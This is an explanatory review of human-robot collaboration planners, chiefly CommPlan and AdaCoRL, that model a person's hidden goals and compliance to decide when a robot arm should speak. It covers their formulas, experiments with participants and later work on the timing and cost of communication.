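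ConTaCT also assumes that everyone who receives a message replans accordingly, but people may ignore the message or prefer their original route. Unhelkar later identified this as a general gap in models of communication between robots. These models leave out latent states such as a person's preferences and their compliance, which is the probability that they change their behavior in response to a message.

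## Experiments with people and a robot arm

Unhelkar, Shah and Shen Li, also at MIT, brought a person's latent states into a robot's planning in two steps, and tested each step with people working beside a robot arm. The first step, AdaCoRL, accounts for the person's current goal, and the second, CommPlan, adds speech and compliance.

### The robot and the kitchen

Both experiments used a UR10, an industrial robot arm, in a mock kitchen where the participant made sandwiches. A motion-capture system tracked the participant's hand. The planner had 0.3 seconds to choose each action, and the arm stopped whenever it came within 0.1 meters of the person.

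In the CommPlan experiment, once the robot arm stopped, it stayed still until the person had moved away, so a wrong prediction was more likely to waste time than to hurt anyone.

### Planning around a hidden goal

Both systems plan with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model with states, actions and rewards in which part of the state is hidden from the robot. The hidden part is the person's latent state x, the place in the kitchen they are heading for or working at. The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible x, and looks for the action with the highest expected total reward under that belief.

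The belief comes from the Agent Markov Model. If the robot sees the person take action a in situation s, its new belief is

b′(x′) ∝ Σ b(x) · π(a|s,x) · Tx(x′|x,s,a),

where the sum runs over the previous latent states x, and ∝ means that the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The policy π favors goals that make the observed movement likely, and Tx allows for a change of goal.

The robot also uses the model to predict the results of its own actions. It can't control the person, so it averages over what they might do:

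T(s′|s,x,aR) = Σ π(aH|s,x) · T(s′|s,aR,aH),

where aR is the robot's action and the sum runs over the person's possible actions aH.

Suppose a person leaves the pantry for either station 1 or station 2, and the robot has a cup to fill at each. In this invented example, reaching for a cup earns 10 points if the person goes to the other station and loses 20 if they come to the same one. If both stations are equally likely, reaching for either cup is worth 0.5·10 − 0.5·20 = −5 on average, so the arm should wait. Once the person's movement indicates a 90 percent chance that they are going to station 2, reaching for the cup at station 1 is worth 0.9·10 − 0.1·20 = 7, so the arm should reach for it.

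AdaCoRL's handover task had about two million states, far too many to compute a complete plan in 0.3 seconds. The solver, a variant of the DESPOT algorithm, simulates a sample of possible futures from the current belief and compares how the available actions turn out. It does this while the arm is still carrying out the previous action.

### AdaCoRL and the missing ingredient

In *Semi-Supervised Learning of Decision-Making Models for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), Unhelkar, Li and Shah tested AdaCoRL on a handover task. The participant needed an ingredient that only the robot had, and the robot had to bring it to the correct one of two cooking areas while the participant was there. A complete trial had three handovers.

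Nine participants worked with three versions of the robot, twice with each, in random order. The versions differed only in their model of the person. The researchers wrote one model by hand and learned the other two from recordings of three other people. For one learned model, they used recordings with the person's goal labeled throughout. For the other, they used constrained variational inference to combine labels for a quarter of the recordings with expert knowledge of the order and minimum length of the activities.

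| Model of the person | Mean handovers, simulated person | Mean handovers, real participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Learned, all labels | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Learned, a quarter of the labels plus expert knowledge | 1.7 | 2.9 |

The hand-written model performed best in simulation because the researchers had based it on the program that controlled the simulated person, an advantage no developer has with a real cook. In the human experiment, the hand-written model still described the simulated person, while the learned models came from recordings of people. The hand-written model did about as well as before, but the model with expert knowledge now outperformed it.

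The fully labeled model was also trained on recordings of people, but it did worst. Unhelkar and colleagues suggest that it fitted those recordings too closely, since they didn't include every order in which a person might visit the stations. Expert knowledge could fill in some of the missing sequences. A further simulation supports this, as the robot completed only 1.4 handovers with a quarter of the labels and no expert knowledge.

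The advantage therefore came from the expert knowledge, not from having fewer labels. A model with all the labels and the same knowledge might have done at least as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

The three models differed significantly in a Friedman test, which compares how they rank for each participant (χ² = 11.6, p < 0.01). This result indicates that at least two of the models differed, but not that 2.9 handovers was reliably better than 2.2, and the paper reports no separate test of that pair. Still, a handover is a more demanding measure than identifying the person's intent in a recording, because the robot has to act on its prediction in time.

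### What CommPlan can say

In the experiment in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020), the robot could talk. A person and the robot had to prepare four meals, each with a sandwich and a cup of juice. The person made and wrapped the sandwiches, and the robot filled the cups with candy, which stood in for juice. There were two cooking stations and two wrapping stations, each with a cup, and the person and robot couldn't use the same station at once.

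The robot had six sentences, of three types:

- Inform: it is going to station 3, to station 4 or back for more juice.
- Ask: where is the person going?
- Command: please make the next sandwich at station 1, or at station 2.

The person could say where they were going, either in reply or unprompted. Numbered labels in the kitchen made it clear which place each sentence referred to.

### The assumed effect of speech

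To learn how people respond to a robot's messages, a developer needs recordings of people with a talking robot, but that robot must already have a rule for when to talk. A bad rule could annoy the participants and distort the data. To avoid this, the researchers recorded three people preparing meals without robot speech, labeled their goals, and learned an Agent Markov Model from 12 of the recordings.

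They then added the effects of speech by hand. If the robot commands a person at the pantry to use station 2, the model replaces its learned prediction with a fixed probability that the person will obey. With a compliance probability of 0.9, for instance, station 2 becomes 90 percent likely, however unlikely it was before. The command has no effect away from the pantry, because the person doesn't have the ingredients. If the robot announces its own destination, the model uses a separate compliance probability that the person will avoid that destination.

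The person's answer to a question changes the robot's belief, but the question doesn't change what the person does. The researchers assumed that people answer 90 percent of the time and that what the robot hears is true 90 percent of the time, which allows for mistakes in speech recognition. They set the chance that the person volunteers the information at 1 percent. The paper gives no values for the two compliance probabilities.

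### The cost of another message

The cost of a message depends on t, the time since the robot last spoke. It enters the plan as a negative reward:

Rc = −ρa · exp[(1 − t/h) · log ρb].

Here h is the length of the interval in which another message counts as an extra interruption. The researchers set ρa = 1, ρb = 15 and h = 3 seconds. A second message immediately after the first has a reward of −15. The reward is −exp(0.5 · log 15), or about −3.9, after 1.5 seconds, and −1 from 3 seconds onward. The paper calls ρb the maximum cost, but the maximum is ρa·ρb, which equals ρb here only because ρa is 1.

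ConTaCT penalized every message equally, so it couldn't distinguish five messages in a minute from five in a row. CommPlan's formula can, though the researchers chose its numbers to suit the size of the task rewards and didn't measure how much interruptions bother people. They also gave the robot a bonus for doing what it had announced and a penalty for failing to.

The robot chooses between movements and messages in the same plan. In the earlier example, it had no good move when the two stations were equally likely. If asking a question loses the robot 1 point and always gets a quick, true answer, asking and then filling the free cup is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If the robot is already 98 percent sure, reaching for the cup at once is worth 0.98·10 − 0.02·20 = 9.4, so it should reach without asking. A command can also help because it makes the person's destination easier to predict.

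Adding speech and the time since the last message increases the planning problem to about 31 million states, with the same 0.3-second limit.

### The CommPlan study

Fifteen people recruited on the MIT campus each prepared the meals six times after a practice run. They worked twice in a row with each of three robots, in random order. One used CommPlan, one was silent, and one followed rules written by the researchers.

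| | Mean task reward | Mean time | Mean messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 s | 5.4 |
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 s | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | −312.2 | 98.7 s | 4.4 |

Rewards differed significantly overall (p = 0.01), and CommPlan earned significantly more than silence (p < 0.05) and the rules (p < 0.01). CommPlan was also 7 seconds faster than silence, but the differences in time were not significant (p = 0.11). Participants' ratings of the robots did not differ significantly either. Unhelkar and colleagues suggest that participants may not have noticed a difference of a few seconds.

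The task reward penalizes both time and collisions. The paper doesn't report them separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions. The reward also leaves out the penalty for sending messages. If each message took off the minimum of 1 point, CommPlan's score would fall by only about 5 points, which wouldn't change the ranking.

The robot with hand-written rules talked almost as much as CommPlan but scored no better than the silent robot, so the ability to speak wasn't enough to improve the score. The rules were a weak baseline, though. The robot asked a question only if no destination had a probability of at least 0.35, so it would never ask about a person choosing evenly between two stations. It could give a command in that case, but only if it expected a conflict and the person was at the pantry.

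The rules also had a larger disadvantage. They determined when the robot spoke, while a separate planner moved the arm using a model of a person who hears nothing. If the robot told someone to use station 2, the planner didn't increase the predicted probability that they would go there. CommPlan's advantage could come from better timing, from movements that take the messages into account, or from both. Testing a robot with the same rules and a planner that accounted for the messages would have helped to separate these effects.

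The study also doesn't show whether the assumed effects of speech were right. CommPlan can do better than staying silent even if its compliance probabilities are far off, and the paper doesn't report how often participants obeyed a command or avoided an announced station. These probabilities were the same for everyone. Participants had a median age of 26, and six of the 15 had worked with robots before. Older workers in a noisy factory might respond quite differently, and two short trials per robot can't show whether people start to ignore it over a full shift.

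CommPlan also sometimes repeated itself. In a video from the experiments, the robot tells the participant twice that it will fill the same cup. The penalty for repeating a message is small once three seconds have passed, and the bonus for keeping an announced commitment may lead the robot to make too many announcements. A developer could lengthen the interval, but Unhelkar and colleagues found the penalty harder to set as the number of possible messages grew.

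### Learning who will comply

The idea of compliance comes from an earlier planner that did learn it from data. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), studied a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot needed to face the door to see it, but the participants at first preferred the other direction. They took part online, clicking to rotate the table and watching videos of the robot's response.

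The researchers estimated each person's compliance as the number of switches to the robot's strategy divided by the number of commands. Someone who switched after the second command scored 0.5. The robot used the distribution of scores as its starting belief about a new partner, updated that belief during the task, and gave way if the person kept refusing.

The main experiment had 151 participants. Everyone adopted the robot's strategy when it could give commands, compared with 60 percent when it couldn't speak. When it could only say "I think I know the best way of doing the task," 79 percent did, which was not significantly more than without speech. Some participants doubted the claim. In a follow-up, the robot explained that it needed to see the door with its front camera, and 94 percent switched.

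Clicking a different button takes no effort, so complete obedience online is weak evidence of how a cook with full hands would respond. But the method of Nikolaidis and colleagues addresses a weakness of CommPlan by letting compliance vary between people. CommPlan lets it vary only between messages and situations. A POMDP could allow all of this variation by treating compliance as another latent state, but the planning problem would be even larger.

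### Speaking to correct a false belief

Rachid Alami's group instead has the robot track what the person believes about the task. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2022) gives the example of a robot that salts the pasta water while the person is in another room. When the person returns, they can see that the stove is on but not that the water is salted. The robot works out what the person could have seen and compares this with the facts. If the difference would change what the person can do or what an action would achieve, the robot looks for the fewest facts that would fix the problem and states them.

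CommPlan can't handle a partner's false beliefs about the task, because it assumes that both partners see the whole task and only their intentions are hidden. The belief-tracking planner can, but it doesn't weigh an interruption against the harm from the mistake, so its plans include communication about every relevant false belief, even one with trivial consequences. The researchers tested it without human participants by generating plans for two tasks from 512 starting situations. On average, about 62 percent of the plans included communication.

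### Later evidence on costs and timing

Unhelkar's group has kept the comparison of costs and benefits. *Socratic*, the coaching system for human teams, interrupts when

g(x*|s) − g(x̂|s) > c + δ.

Here g is the expected team score, x̂ is the team's inferred combination of intents, x* is the best combination, c is the cost of interrupting, and δ is an extra margin against needless advice. The developers ran a randomized trial with 30 people in each group, all working with a simulated robot on a website. In a box-moving task, the coached group averaged 90.8 points after deducting interruption costs, compared with 78.6 for the group without coaching. In a flood rescue task, the coached group saved 6.1 victims, compared with 5.3. Both differences were significant.

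This trial is better evidence than CommPlan's that occasional advice helps, because it had more participants and its score includes the interruptions. But the control group had no coach, so the trial doesn't show that this rule is better than another way of timing the advice. The developers still set the probability of accepting a suggestion to 0.9 by hand.

Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Timing the Message* that CommPlan treats speaking as instantaneous. They estimate that speech takes 0.3 seconds per word, so CommPlan's eight-word request to make a sandwich at a particular station would last about 2.4 seconds, or eight planning steps. By then the person may already have chosen a station.

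Their own assistant plans for both speaking time and the listener's reaction time. In simulations, it succeeded in 97 percent of spacecraft landings and 93 percent of highway drives, compared with 22 and 28 percent for an assistant that ignored both delays. An assistant that accounted only for speaking time succeeded in 94 and 87 percent, so planning for speaking time produced most of the gain. The simulated listeners, however, reacted with exactly the delay the assistant had trained on. In the landing task, success fell to 11 percent or less with longer reaction delays, even when the assistant had trained on those delays.

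How heavily a robot's planner should penalize communication also depends on what is at stake. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026), 32 participants gave instructions to robots that either confirmed them aloud or simply acted. Participants found silent action least effortful when the robot had understood correctly. When it hadn't, they had to notice and correct the error themselves. In tasks where mistakes had serious consequences, they valued the confirmation despite the extra effort. CommPlan can represent part of this, since a larger penalty for mistakes makes a question more worthwhile, but it cannot count reassurance as a benefit.

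### Language models that choose when to talk

A system that uses a language model isn't limited to six sentences, but it still has to decide when to stay silent. *DiscussLLM* (2025) trains a model to either contribute or output a special marker for silence at each turn of a group conversation. The model only converses, so it doesn't have to choose between speaking and moving an arm.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, apply a similar choice to a household robot that works with the same person over several days. A model that handles images and text estimates what the person wants, and a further component decides whether to ask before acting. The researchers score the result as

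U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

A robot that helps correctly 80 percent of the time and asks a question at every other step scores 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53, which is lower than the 0.6 scored by a robot that never asks and is right 60 percent of the time. Each question lowers the score as much as an extra step on which the robot failed to help, whether it interrupts someone carrying a hot pan or sitting on the sofa. Asking still improved both accuracy and this score, but the people in the tests were simulated.

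In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a talking robot with 18 participants. Either partner can propose who should do the next step, and the other can accept or refuse. The planner divides the work using an estimate of how willing the person is to help, which plays a role similar to compliance. The system completed more tasks than one relying on a language model alone, and participants had a better experience with it. It allows the back-and-forth conversation that some of CommPlan's participants said they wanted.
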